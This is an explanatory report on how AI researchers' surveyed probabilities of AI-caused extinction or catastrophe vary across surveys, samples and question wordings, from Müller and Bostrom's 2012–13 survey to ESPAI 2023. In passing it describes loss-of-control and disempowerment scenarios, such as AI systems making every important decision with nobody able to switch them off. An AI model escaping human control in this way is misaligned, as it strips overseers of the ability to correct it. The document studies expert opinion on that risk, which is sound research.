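# How AI researchers' estimates of extinction and catastrophe differ between surveys and question wordings

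## The surveys and the people who answered them

Since 2012, several research teams have asked AI researchers how likely advanced AI is to lead to human extinction or a similarly severe disaster. The results usually reach the public as a single percentage, but 5%, 16%, 18% and 36% have all been presented as what AI researchers think about catastrophe. The first two come from one question in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which 1,321 people answered. Their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The 18% is a mean from 2012–13, and about two thirds of the replies behind it came from people who had attended particular conferences. The 36% is the share of a group of language-technology researchers who agreed, in 2022, that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as nuclear war, so it is not a probability estimate.

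### Who received the questions

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, ran the earliest of these surveys and reported the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a survey series led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. Its organizers invite people who have recently published at leading AI venues to take part. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the first round, held in 2016. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) reports the first results of the 2022 round, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) covers the 2022 and 2023 rounds together. Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a related survey in 2019.

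The NLP Community Metasurvey surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023) describes its method and findings.

| Survey | Date | Population | Approached | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | Nov 2012 – May 2013 | Four groups, described below | 549 | 170 (31%) |
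| ESPAI 2016 | May – June 2016 | Authors at the 2015 NeurIPS (then NIPS) and ICML conferences | 1,634 | 352 (21%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | Authors at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018 | 2,652 | 524 (20%) |
| NLP Community Metasurvey | May – June 2022 | Active authors in computational linguistics | Open call; population of 6,323 | 327 (5%) |
| ESPAI 2022 | June – Aug 2022 | A random half of 2021 NeurIPS and ICML authors | About 4,271 | 738 (17%) |
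| ESPAI 2023 | Oct 2023 | 2022 authors at six AI venues | 18,459 working addresses | 2,778 (15%) |

Müller and Bostrom surveyed four quite different groups. The PT-AI group had attended a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 43 of its 88 members replied. The AGI group had attended two Oxford conferences in December 2012 on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's, and 72 of 111 replied. EETN is the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and 26 of its roughly 250 members replied. TOP100 was a list of the hundred most-cited living authors in AI, of whom 29 replied.

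Müller had organized the Thessaloniki conference, and he and Bostrom had organized one of the Oxford meetings and hosted the other. These events supplied 115 of the 170 replies, from people who knew who was asking. Müller and Bostrom acknowledge this. They describe the PT-AI participants as mostly theorists, often critical of large claims about progress, and the AGI participants as committed to the pursuit of general AI. Anyone who belonged to two groups filled in one questionnaire but was counted in both, so the 170 replies may come from fewer than 170 people.

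Müller and Bostrom warned the TOP100 group in their letter that the results would reflect researchers' actual views only if nearly everybody replied, but most of the group did not. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher known for his criticism of AI and a keynote speaker in Thessaloniki, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire" and called any discussion of imminent superintelligence misguided. Müller and Bostrom worried that others had stayed away for the same reason, so they picked 28 non-respondents at random from PT-AI and TOP100 and pressed them by email to respond. Three did. Their answers did not suggest that non-respondents expect advanced AI later, but three people are too few to settle the question. The comparison also covered only dates, not whether non-respondents saw less danger.

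The Metasurvey team recruited people through Twitter, an email to members of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), flyers and stickers at the association's 2022 conference, and personal messages, rather than from an invitation list. It promised a $10 donation to charity for each respondent. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 were in the target population, people with at least two ACL publications in the previous three years. All the published results use only those 327 responses, although 480 is often given as the sample size. The 327 make up about 5% of the target population and do not represent it well. Michael and colleagues found that 58% lived in the United States, compared with 35% of ACL members, and 8% in Asia and the Pacific, compared with 26%. Twitter was the most common route to the survey, and the team suspects it was a large source of bias.

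ESPAI has the cleanest sampling of these surveys, since its organizers try to contact every author at the chosen venues, or a random half of them. The 2023 round added four venues to the original two. Authors from the old and new venues gave similar answers, so the added venues probably explain little of any change between 2022 and 2023. Zhang and colleagues surveyed the same kind of population, but AI Impacts cautions that they reworded many questions, including the definition of the AI being asked about, and that much of their data can't be compared directly with ESPAI's.

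### What the terms mean

Müller and Bostrom and the ESPAI team both ask about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) but define it differently. Müller and Bostrom's HLMI can carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The ESPAI team's HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", leaving aside roles such as jury service where being human is itself an advantage. A system that matched the average worker in most jobs would meet the first definition, but it would not meet the second if humans were still better or cheaper at any task the second definition covers.

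Grace and colleagues based ESPAI's definition of HLMI on Müller and Bostrom's but deliberately made it more demanding. They point out that a weaker definition should, other things being equal, produce earlier forecasts. It may also affect judgements of risk, because both surveys ask people to suppose that HLMI exists and then judge its long-run effect on humanity. Müller and Bostrom's respondents were therefore judging a less capable machine than ESPAI's. Müller and Bostrom later conceded that they should have made clear whether "most professions" meant most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do.

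An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The definition includes a catastrophe whose few survivors could never recover, but not a war that killed a billion people if societies later rebuilt. Müller and Bostrom used the phrase in their questionnaire without defining it, so each respondent had to decide what it covered.

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are listed in order, and the mean is their sum divided by the number of answers. If five researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 64%, the median is 5%, but the mean is 16% because the 64% answer raises it. If that answer were 20% instead, the median would still be 5% and the mean would drop to about 7%.

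### Who chose to reply

ESPAI 2023 had a response rate of 15%, which is ordinary for a survey of its size. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26% and the expected rate was around 10% for surveys that invited more than 20,000 people. A low response rate biases the results only if the people who didn't respond hold different views from those who did, and the ESPAI team took several steps to prevent and detect this bias.

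In a pilot, the team offered $50 to one group of 1,003 researchers and nothing to another group of the same size. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone, reasoning that payment draws in people who have no special interest in the subject.

The organizers also kept the invitation vague, describing the topic as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk. Recipients could still have worked out that the survey would ask about it, because the emails linked to earlier rounds and included some of the organizers' names and affiliations. In 2023, 95% of the people who started the survey finished it, up from 73% in 2022, so few could have quit the 2023 survey because they disliked the extinction questions.

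The team used public information to compare random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents by gender, region, seniority, citations and employer. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average invitee. Most of these characteristics had little connection with people's answers, but region was an exception. People in Asia replied somewhat less often, and respondents who took their first degree there gave higher probabilities of extinction or a comparable loss of human power, so a balanced sample might have given slightly higher estimates. Such a comparison cannot show what the non-respondents think about AI.

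A more pointed concern is that people already alarmed about AI were more willing to take part. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace grants that AI safety researchers probably respond more often, but argues that there are too few of them to matter much. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, an option the questionnaire described as meaning a particular interest in the topic. Almost anyone who works on AI safety would choose that option, so safety researchers made up at most roughly 10% of respondents.

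People who had thought more about these impacts reported higher risks when asked directly about extinction or a similar loss of power. The median was 9% among those who had thought about them "a lot" or "a great deal", and 5% among those who had thought about them little or very little. Thinking about the impacts may make people more worried, or people who are already worried may spend more time thinking about them.

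A much starker contrast in the same paper's appendix is inconsistent with its other results. In one table, 71% of the 1,113 people who had thought most and 34% of the 621 who had thought least gave an "extremely bad" outcome more than a 10% chance. That is about 1,000 people. But only 38% of all 2,704 respondents to that question, or about 1,030 people, gave it 10% or more. Fewer than 3% of the remaining respondents could then have done so, which is hard to believe because they fell between the two groups in how much they had thought. The next table gives both groups a median of 5%, which is impossible if 71% of one group answered above 10%. The medians of 9% and 5% on the extinction questions are safer evidence.

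They also support Grace's best argument. If the least engaged respondents have a median of 5%, the same as the whole sample, then enthusiasts for AI safety cannot be producing that median. The argument is weaker for the mean, which a small group with very high answers can raise substantially. It also doesn't account for people who, like Dreyfus, stay out because they reject the exercise. In the 2024 round of ESPAI, the organizers invited people who declined the survey to give their reasons. Twelve did, and two of them listed among their motives a wish to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research. Twelve volunteers out of tens of thousands of invitees are far too few to estimate how common this motive is, but their answers show that it exists.

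### How good researchers are at forecasting

Even a survey with a perfectly representative sample would measure only what AI researchers believe. Grace and colleagues say that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and that subject experts have often forecast badly. But AI researchers know the technology and have watched it develop, and the average of many rough guesses can be more accurate than most of the individual guesses.

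The answers about timing are a reason for caution about the catastrophe estimates. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI, in ESPAI's sense, by 2047, but it did not reach 50% for the full automation of all occupations, which sounds like nearly the same event, until 2116. The 50% point for HLMI was 17 years away when people named the year in which it would reach a given probability, and 34 years away when they gave probabilities for fixed years. The HLMI date also moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. If researchers' dates depend this much on a question's wording and the year it was asked, their probabilities of catastrophe deserve no more confidence, since nobody can check those against past cases.

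AI Impacts says the surveys show that some people who work in AI worry about extinction, contrary to a common assumption, whether or not their forecasts are accurate. Grace recommends treating the numbers as rough estimates and a reason for closer study.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the later journal article, reported that respondents in October 2023 expected AI to solve a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 27 years, or around 2050. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, three months after a prominent annual review reported that AI trailed people in competition mathematics. Olympiad problems have known solutions, so the medal did not test the forecast, but it does show how fast a judgement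 about AI and mathematics could go out of date. The 27-year estimate records opinion in 2023 and is not a guide to what AI can do in late 2026. The forecast's wording also requires the AI to take a list of such problems and solve one "without more input from humans", so a proof that mathematicians and an AI system worked out together would not count.

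## Dividing 100% among outcomes: the chance of an "extremely bad" result

Müller and Bostrom's 18% comes from an allocation question, which asks people to divide 100% among a list of outcomes. The ESPAI team and Zhang's team later used almost the same question, so its answers form the longest roughly comparable series, from 2012 to 2023.

### How the question works

Respondents read a definition of HLMI and assume it will exist at some point, however unlikely they think that is. They then assign probabilities, which must add up to 100%, to five possible overall effects on humanity in the long run: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad and extremely bad. Müller and Bostrom's online form showed the total in green at 100% and in red otherwise. The 2022 AI Impacts questionnaire had five boxes, each starting at 0, with the total underneath.

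Someone might answer 20%, 30%, 25%, 15% and 10%. The final 10% is the chance of an extremely bad result if HLMI arrives. If they thought HLMI had only an 80% chance of ever existing, the chance that it would both arrive and turn out extremely badly would be 0.8 × 10%, or 8%. Seven people ticked "never" when Müller and Bostrom asked for the year by which HLMI would be 50% likely to exist, but they still had to assume it would exist when answering the outcome question. That question also has no deadline, so a disaster centuries after HLMI arrives would count.

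Each person's answers add up to 100%, so the means do too, apart from rounding. The medians may not add up to 100%, because each is the middle answer for a single outcome. The 2016 ESPAI medians that Grace and colleagues reported were 20%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%, which add up to 80%.

### The change of label

Müller and Bostrom labelled the worst outcome "Extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". In ESPAI it became "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and Zhang's team kept that wording. Müller and Bostrom's parenthesis reads as a definition, so that only an existential catastrophe counts as extremely bad. ESPAI's gives an example, so respondents must decide for themselves what else counts.

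In the earlier example, a war kills a billion people before societies rebuild. A careful respondent would have to count that war as "on balance bad" under Müller and Bostrom's label, but could reasonably call it extremely bad under ESPAI's. A permanent worldwide dictatorship could count as extremely bad under either label, although a respondent who did not know the term "existential catastrophe" might think it meant only extinction.

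Read literally, ESPAI's category is wider, so respondents should assign it more probability. But the example may have lowered their estimates by leading them to think only of extinction. None of these surveys tested the two labels against each other, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### Where the 18% comes from

Müller and Bostrom reported the mean probability that each of their four groups gave to each outcome.

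| Group | Replies to the survey | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 | 17% | 24% | 23% | 17% | 18% |
| AGI | 72 | 28% | 25% | 12% | 12% | 24% |
| EETN | 26 | 31% | 30% | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| TOP100 | 29 | 20% | 40% | 19% | 13% | 8% |
| All | 170 | 24% | 28% | 17% | 13% | 18% |

The overall figure for "extremely bad" is an average in which each group counts in proportion to its number of replies. From the rounded group means, it works out as

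(43 × 18 + 72 × 24 + 26 × 6 + 29 × 8) ÷ 170 = 2,890 ÷ 170 = 17%.

The published figure is 18%. Rounding in the group means can change the result by at most half a point, so the published figure is probably based on slightly different numbers of people, perhaps because some skipped this question.

The AGI group, from the two Oxford conferences, supplied 42% of the replies and had the highest mean, so it accounts for about 10 of the 17 percentage points. The other three groups average about 12%. The Greek association and the most-cited authors together average 7%, while the two conference groups average 22%. The 18% therefore depends heavily on how many people from each group replied. With the same answers but fewer conference participants, it would have been much lower.

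Müller and Bostrom call PT-AI and AGI the "theoretical" groups and the other two the "technical" ones. These names are a little misleading, because they report that the vast majority of AGI participants do technical work. The AGI group stands out for its commitment to general AI, and one of its two conferences was about the risks.

### The "one in three" headline

The abstract of Müller and Bostrom's paper puts the chance that the development of advanced AI turns out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity at about one in three. This is the sum of the 13% for "on balance bad" and the 18% for "extremely bad", or 31%, so it includes outcomes in which AI leaves people somewhat worse off without a catastrophe. It is a reasonable summary of how likely respondents thought a harmful result was, but not an estimate of existential catastrophe.

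The total for the two bad outcomes also varied by group, from 36% in the AGI group and 35% in PT-AI to 21% among the most-cited authors and 19% in the Greek association. Müller and Bostrom present the result as a finding about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. But the question was about HLMI, although it came right after one about how soon superintelligence would follow.

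The same sum for ESPAI 2022 is also 31%, with 17% for "on balance bad" and 14% for "extremely bad". AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) describes this as the probability researchers gave to AI making the world "markedly worse", which is rather stronger than "on balance bad". The match with 2012–13 is partly a coincidence, since the two surveys had such different respondents.

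### Results from 2016 to 2023

The later surveys all went to researchers who had published at leading AI venues. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports the 2019 results.

| Survey | Answers to this question | Median for "extremely bad" | Mean | People answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | Not reported | 5% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 373 | 2% | 7% | Not reported |
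| ESPAI 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| ESPAI 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The median chance given to an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in all three ESPAI rounds, even though AI Impacts found that the share of respondents who gave it at least a 50% chance rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022. A quarter of the 2022 respondents answered 0%. The median for an "extremely good" outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in both later rounds, so researchers had become less hopeful.

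Zhang and colleagues' 2% may be lower because most of their respondents saw a less demanding definition of HLMI than the one in ESPAI. Their definition required machines together to perform more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, and respondents might consider a less capable machine less dangerous. A smaller group, recontacted from the 2016 survey, saw ESPAI's definition instead. Zhang and colleagues scored each outcome from −2 (extremely bad) to +2 (extremely good) and found no significant difference in average score between the two groups. This is some evidence against the explanation, but the recontacted group was so small that the test could have missed a modest effect, and the average could stay similar even if the chance of an extremely bad outcome changed.

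On the same scale, the overall score was 0.59 in 2019, compared with 0.52 in 2016. Both are about midway between "neutral" and "on balance good". The difference was not statistically significant, so the lower median in 2019 is weak evidence that researchers' general outlook had changed.

Between 2022 and 2023, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of people answering 10% or more fell by ten points. Some of this may be a real change of opinion, but only 76% of participants (559 of 738) answered the question in 2022, compared with 97% in 2023. If those who didn't answer in 2022 were less worried than those who did, the 2022 mean was too high and the real fall was smaller than it appears.

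In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that 64% of respondents gave some probability to both the best and the worst outcome. Among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least 5% to an extremely good one. In the 2019 survey, 11% of respondents put all of their probability on the two good outcomes, which Zhang and colleagues suggest may be a sign of overconfidence.

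### Whether concern fell after 2013

Most of the gap between Müller and Bostrom's 18% and ESPAI's 5% disappears once the figures measure the same thing, so the raw gap is weak evidence that AI researchers became much less worried.

The 18% is a mean, while the 5% is a median. ESPAI's means were 14% in 2022 and 9% in 2023. Grace and colleagues reported no mean for 2016, the round closest in time to Müller and Bostrom's survey, so the means can't be compared for that round. ESPAI's 2022 means are similar to Müller and Bostrom's across the whole scale. From best outcome to worst, Müller and Bostrom's were 24%, 28%, 17%, 13% and 18%, and ESPAI's were 24%, 26%, 18%, 17% and 14%.

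The samples also differed. ESPAI surveyed published AI researchers. The most similar groups in the earlier survey were the Greek association and the most-cited authors, whose combined mean was 7%. The fairest comparison is therefore between that 2012–13 figure and the later means of 7%, 14% and 9%. On these figures, concern among technical researchers stayed level or rose.

It isn't certain that researchers' estimates of an "extremely bad" result rose. The earlier 7% mean rests on 55 replies, so one person changing an answer from 0% to 100% would move it by almost two percentage points. Only a tenth of the Greek association replied, and the most-cited authors were older and more senior than typical conference authors. ESPAI also used a wider label for the outcome and asked about a more capable machine, and either difference could have raised its figures without any change in what researchers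 believed. The 2019 survey, whose definition of HLMI was less demanding than ESPAI's, had the same 7% mean as the technical groups in 2012–13. This is consistent with the changed wording having raised ESPAI's figures, but doesn't establish that it did.

The team behind the 2016 survey contacted 1,634 people, and the median respondent gave a 5% probability to an "extremely bad" outcome. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* wrongly describes this as a survey of 1,634 experts, "5% of whom predicted an extremely catastrophic outcome". It does correctly separate Müller and Bostrom's technical researchers, at around 7%, from the more speculative fields, at around 20%.

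### Whether "extremely bad" means extinction

Since ESPAI's label gives extinction only as an example, respondents might have assigned most of the 5% to lesser disasters. Grace (2022) conceded in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that the level of badness in the question "seemed ambiguous in retrospect". That year the team added two direct questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" and asked some respondents one or the other. The median answers were 5% and 10%.

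AI Impacts infers that much of the probability on "extremely bad" refers to disasters on the level of extinction. If researchers had mostly been thinking of milder outcomes, their answers should have been lower when the question named extinction and severe disempowerment, but they were not. This is good evidence against the view that the 5% refers only to ordinary harms.

The answers are weaker evidence about what the "extremely bad" category contains. In 2023 the general question about extinction or severe disempowerment had a mean of 16.2%, while the mean for "extremely bad" outcomes was 9%. Extinction and severe disempowerment are both extremely bad, so a consistent person would give the wider category at least as high a probability, unless they expected AI to cause one of these outcomes without ever reaching HLMI. The change of format evidently affected the answers, for reasons covered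 with the direct questions. Because the mean for the narrower category is higher, the two figures cannot show how much of the "extremely bad" category is extinction or severe disempowerment.

Question order is another difficulty, because respondents saw the allocation question, with "human extinction" in its label, before the direct questions at the end of the survey. Some may have roughly repeated their earlier number, which would make the medians agree whatever they had in mind when they answered the allocation question. Nearly everyone in 2023 answered both kinds of question, so comparing each person's two answers from that round would be a better test than comparing medians.

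In the AI Impacts *FAQ*, Grace later gave evidence against reading the results as a risk of literal extinction. She lists uncertainty about which outcomes people imagine among the survey's main limitations. Some respondents wrote in risks other than extinction, and in her experience AI researchers often express more concern about other problems. The direct questions cannot resolve this uncertainty because they combine extinction with severe disempowerment. The safest description of the 5% is the median chance of an outcome that respondents considered extremely bad, with extinction as the example they were shown.

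People who answer 5% may also not mean one in twenty. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) acknowledged that the result might reflect "misuse of small probabilities". The *FAQ* describes an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which people saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then gave their own estimates in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those people gave when asked in the usual way. Grace replies that someone who believed the risk was tiny would naturally enter 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that many respondents gave figures well above 5%, which are hard to explain as attempts to express a minute chance. A simple rounding error is therefore unlikely, but respondents might still abandon 5% if they first compared it with more familiar risks. Grace herself thinks the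 effect deserves attention, although she knew of only one experiment that had found it.

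## Asking outright about extinction, disempowerment and loss of control

Each of ESPAI's direct questions asks for the probability of a single event. AI Impacts added them in 2022 because the category "extremely bad" had proved ambiguous, and by 2023 it was using three versions. Each respondent saw one version, chosen at random, so any large difference between the groups' answers should come from the wording. This is the best experiment on wording in any survey of AI researchers' views on catastrophe.

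### The three versions

All three versions describe the same outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The general version asks for the probability of "future AI advances causing" it. The loss-of-control version replaces those words with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing". The 100-year version, new in 2023, adds "within the next 100 years" to the end of the general version.

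About half of the 2023 respondents saw the general version and a quarter saw each of the others. Together they gave 2,637 answers, which is 95% of everyone who took part. In 2022 only 311 people answered a direct question. Grace and colleagues reported these results:

| Version | Year | Answers | Median | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | 22.1 |
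| General | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 |
| Loss of control | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | 26.2 |
| Loss of control | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 |
| Within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 |

In 2023, 47% of people asked the general version answered 10% or more, compared with 51% for the loss of control version and 41% for the 100-year version. Where people had studied mattered about as much as the wording. Across the direct questions, the median was 10% among respondents with a first degree from Asia and 5% among those with one from North America or Europe.

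The 100-year question has a lower mean than the general one, as it should, because the general question also covers later disasters. Taken at face value, the two means imply that nearly nine tenths of the risk falls in the next hundred years. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI Impacts Survey: December 2023 Edition* thought it far-fetched, though possible, that much of the risk lies further off. It is less far-fetched for anyone who shared the survey's combined forecast, in which the chance that all occupations are automated did not reach 50% until 2116. The difference between the two means is also small enough to be due to chance.

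### What "disempowerment" adds

Severe disempowerment covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose power on a scale comparable to extinction. For example, they might live under AI systems that make every important decision and nobody can ever switch off. AI Impacts explains in its *FAQ* that it wanted to include any scenario that is effectively the end of humanity, not only those in which everyone dies.

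As a result, no version covers extinction alone. Someone who answers 10% might mean 9% for disempowerment and 1% for extinction, or the reverse. The data therefore don't support a headline that gives the 5% median as the chance that AI kills everyone. AI Impacts adds that the word "extinction" may bring different causes to mind from "disempowerment", so combining them could affect how people think about the question as well as which outcomes they count. Randomly assigning some respondents a fourth version that named only extinction would show how much of the probability depends on the longer phrase.

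### The loss-of-control anomaly

The general version covers human extinction caused by any AI advance, whether through a system that nobody can control or in another way, such as a group of people using AI to engineer a deadly virus. Its probability therefore cannot be lower than the probability for loss of control alone, and anyone who takes misuse seriously should put it noticeably higher. Of the respondents whom Grace and colleagues asked about misuse in 2023, 73% thought that AI helping dangerous groups to make powerful tools deserved substantial or extreme concern. Yet the loss-of-control version had the higher mean and twice the median in both years.

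No individual contradicted themselves, because nobody answered both versions. The inconsistency lies between groups that random assignment should have made alike.

Grace called the 2022 result weird and suggested that it might be chance, since different people had answered each version and the median lay close to the divide between 5% and 10%. The figures in the table are enough to check this, although the calculation is not the survey team's own. The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers vary. It gives the standard error, which is roughly how far a difference between two sample means is likely to stray from the true difference. For 2023 the standard error is

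√(23² ÷ 1,321 + 26² ÷ 661) = √(0.40 + 1.02) ≈ 1.2 percentage points.

The gap between the means was 3.2 points, or 2.7 standard errors. If the wording made no difference, a gap that large in either direction would occur less than 1% of the time. The 2022 gap was larger, at 4.8 points, but there were so few answers that the standard error was 2.7 points, and a gap of that size would occur by chance about 8% of the time. Chance was therefore a reasonable explanation in 2022, but it is a poor one now that a much larger sample has produced the same result.

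Perhaps naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine. "Future AI advances" is abstract, and a respondent who cannot think of how they would lead to extinction may enter a low number. "Human inability to control" describes one way it could happen. Similarly, people might judge a flood from a burst dam to be more likely than a flood from any cause, because they can picture the dam bursting.

Another possible explanation is that some respondents misread the question as conditional and gave the chance of disaster *if* humans lose control. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance of losing control and a 40% chance that this would then lead to extinction or severe disempowerment. The correct answer is 0.3 × 40%, or 12%, but a researcher who misread the question would answer 40%. If one in nine respondents answered 40% instead of 12%, the mean would rise by about three percentage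 points, nearly the whole gap.

The published figures are consistent with both explanations. Answers to the loss-of-control version vary more widely, which could happen if a minority misread the question or if everyone's answers rose by the same proportion. Respondents to the 2022 questionnaire could comment on how they had interpreted the question, and those comments would be a good place to look for misreadings.

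The anomaly also undermines an inference in the *FAQ*. Grace reasons that if one random group puts the risk within 100 years at 5% or more, researchers as a whole must put the risk over all time at 5% or more. By the same reasoning, the 10% median for loss of control means that researchers put the general risk at 10% or more, yet the median among people asked about the general risk was 5%. Evidently, answers from separate groups can be inconsistent even when the questions are logically connected.

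The general version of the question produced the 5% median directly, so that figure doesn't depend on this inference. AI Impacts also considered how missing answers might have affected it. The median would still have been 5% if the least worried 5% of participants had left before the direct questions and the least worried 5% of the rest had skipped them.

### Why direct answers were higher than allocation answers

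In 2023 the same people answered both kinds of question. Their mean for an "extremely bad" outcome was 9% on the allocation question, while the mean across the three direct versions, weighted by number of answers, was about 16.6%. The median was 5% for both the allocation question and the general direct version. Most of the gap between the means of those two questions must therefore come from the more worried half of respondents, since the other half answered between 0% and 5% on both.

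The two formats also show different trends. Between 2022 and 2023 the allocation mean fell from 14% to 9%, while the general direct mean rose by half a point and the loss-of-control mean fell by about one point. Combining the two direct changes, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a fall of 0.2 points with a standard error of 1.5, so a five-point fall in the direct answers is unlikely. Someone who quoted only the allocation question could therefore report that concern had dropped by a third in a year, even though the direct answers showed little change.

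The heavier dropout in 2022 does not easily explain this. If it inflated that year's allocation mean, it would also have inflated the direct means, because the direct questions came at the end, and both formats should then have shown a fall.

#### Drift towards an even split

Partition dependence is the tendency for people's probabilities to drift towards an even split of the options a question offers. The allocation question has five options, so an even split gives 20% to each. A direct question implies two options, that the event happens or that it doesn't, so an even split gives 50%. The drift would raise both answers, but the direct one more, which matches the pattern in 2023.

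A simple model shows how strong the effect would have to be. Suppose everyone's answer is a weighted average of their real belief and the even split, and that their belief is the same for both questions. Means of 9% and 16.2% then require a weight of 24% on the even split and an average belief of about 5.5%:

- allocation: 0.76 × 5.5% + 0.24 × 20% ≈ 9%
- direct: 0.76 × 5.5% + 0.24 × 50% ≈ 16.2%

The model fits the means but not the individual answers. With a 24% weight on an even split, even a person who believed the risk was zero would answer 12% (0.24 × 50%) on the direct question, but at least half of the respondents answered 5% or less. The model also fits the 2022 results poorly. The means for the two formats that year were 14% and 15.7%, which require a weight of only 6%, and there is no obvious reason why the pull of an even split would have quadrupled in a year.

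Partition dependence cannot explain the gap in general, but it could account for part of it if it affects only some people, such as those who write 50% because they have no idea.

#### Changes to the survey between the two years

The answer format seems to have changed little, since AI Impacts describes the 2023 questions as nearly identical to those of 2022. But in 2023 the allocation question became the only one people couldn't skip. Respondents with no real view had to answer it, and if they put most of their 100% on neutral or mildly good outcomes, they would have lowered the mean for "extremely bad".

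The preceding questions may matter more. In 2022 the allocation question followed a block about whether machine intelligence would bring explosive technological progress. In 2023 about half of the respondents had just rated a set of dangers, new to the survey that year, that included misinformation and economic inequality. Thinking about such harms could lead people to move probability from "extremely bad" to "on balance bad". The survey chose at random who saw these questions, so comparing the allocation answers of people who did and didn't see them would be a fair test of this effect.

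Question order could also have raised the answers to the direct questions. In AI Impacts' 2022 questionnaire, those questions came right after a section on AI safety. One block in that section summarized the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a highly capable AI might give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. But the two formats gave similar means that year, so this order does not explain why the means later diverged.

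#### Whether disempowerment counts as bad

The same LessWrong commenter raised the possibility that some people regard severe disempowerment as good, then realized they had misread which questions were being compared. The idea still fits the gap between formats, since such a person could give a high probability when asked directly and still put little on "extremely bad". But to explain the whole gap of about seven points, one respondent in fourteen would have to be certain of a disempowerment that they did not consider extremely bad. That seems unlikely, because the question describes the outcome as comparable to extinction.

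### Extinction by 2100, and the effect of example odds

Karger and colleagues asked participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament a narrower question, the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 (*Forecasting Existential Risks*, 2023). They defined extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000, so a future in which billions of people survived but were disempowered would not count.

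Grace and colleagues give the results by group, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Group | Median | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10.00% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14.0% |

Eighty-eight superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events) took part, along with 59 specialists in AI, nuclear or biological risk and 15 specialists in existential risk generally.

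The closest ESPAI result is the 5% median for the 100-year version. The tournament's AI experts gave a lower figure, 3%, as expected, because their question left out disempowerment and had a slightly earlier deadline. The interval around the 3% runs from 0.5% to 10%, so the tournament is not evidence that its AI experts and ESPAI's respondents really disagreed.

The difference between groups within the tournament is clearer, because both groups answered the same question with the same definition. The AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. The AI experts may know something the superforecasters don't, or people who choose to work on a technology may overrate its importance. Nobody can yet check either group's answer against the outcome.

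An experiment by Karger and colleagues shifted estimates far more than any change of wording in ESPAI. The researchers showed college graduates the odds of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked them to answer as "1 in X". This cut the graduates' estimates nearly a million-fold, which would turn 5% into about one in 20 million. Because the two changes were made together, it is hard to know which mattered more.

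This shows a limit of ESPAI's experiment. Its three versions vary the cause and the deadline, but everyone answers with a percentage and nobody sees example odds. Similar medians across the versions show that researchers' answers are fairly stable under small changes of wording, but not that they would stay similar if researchers were asked for a number in a different way.

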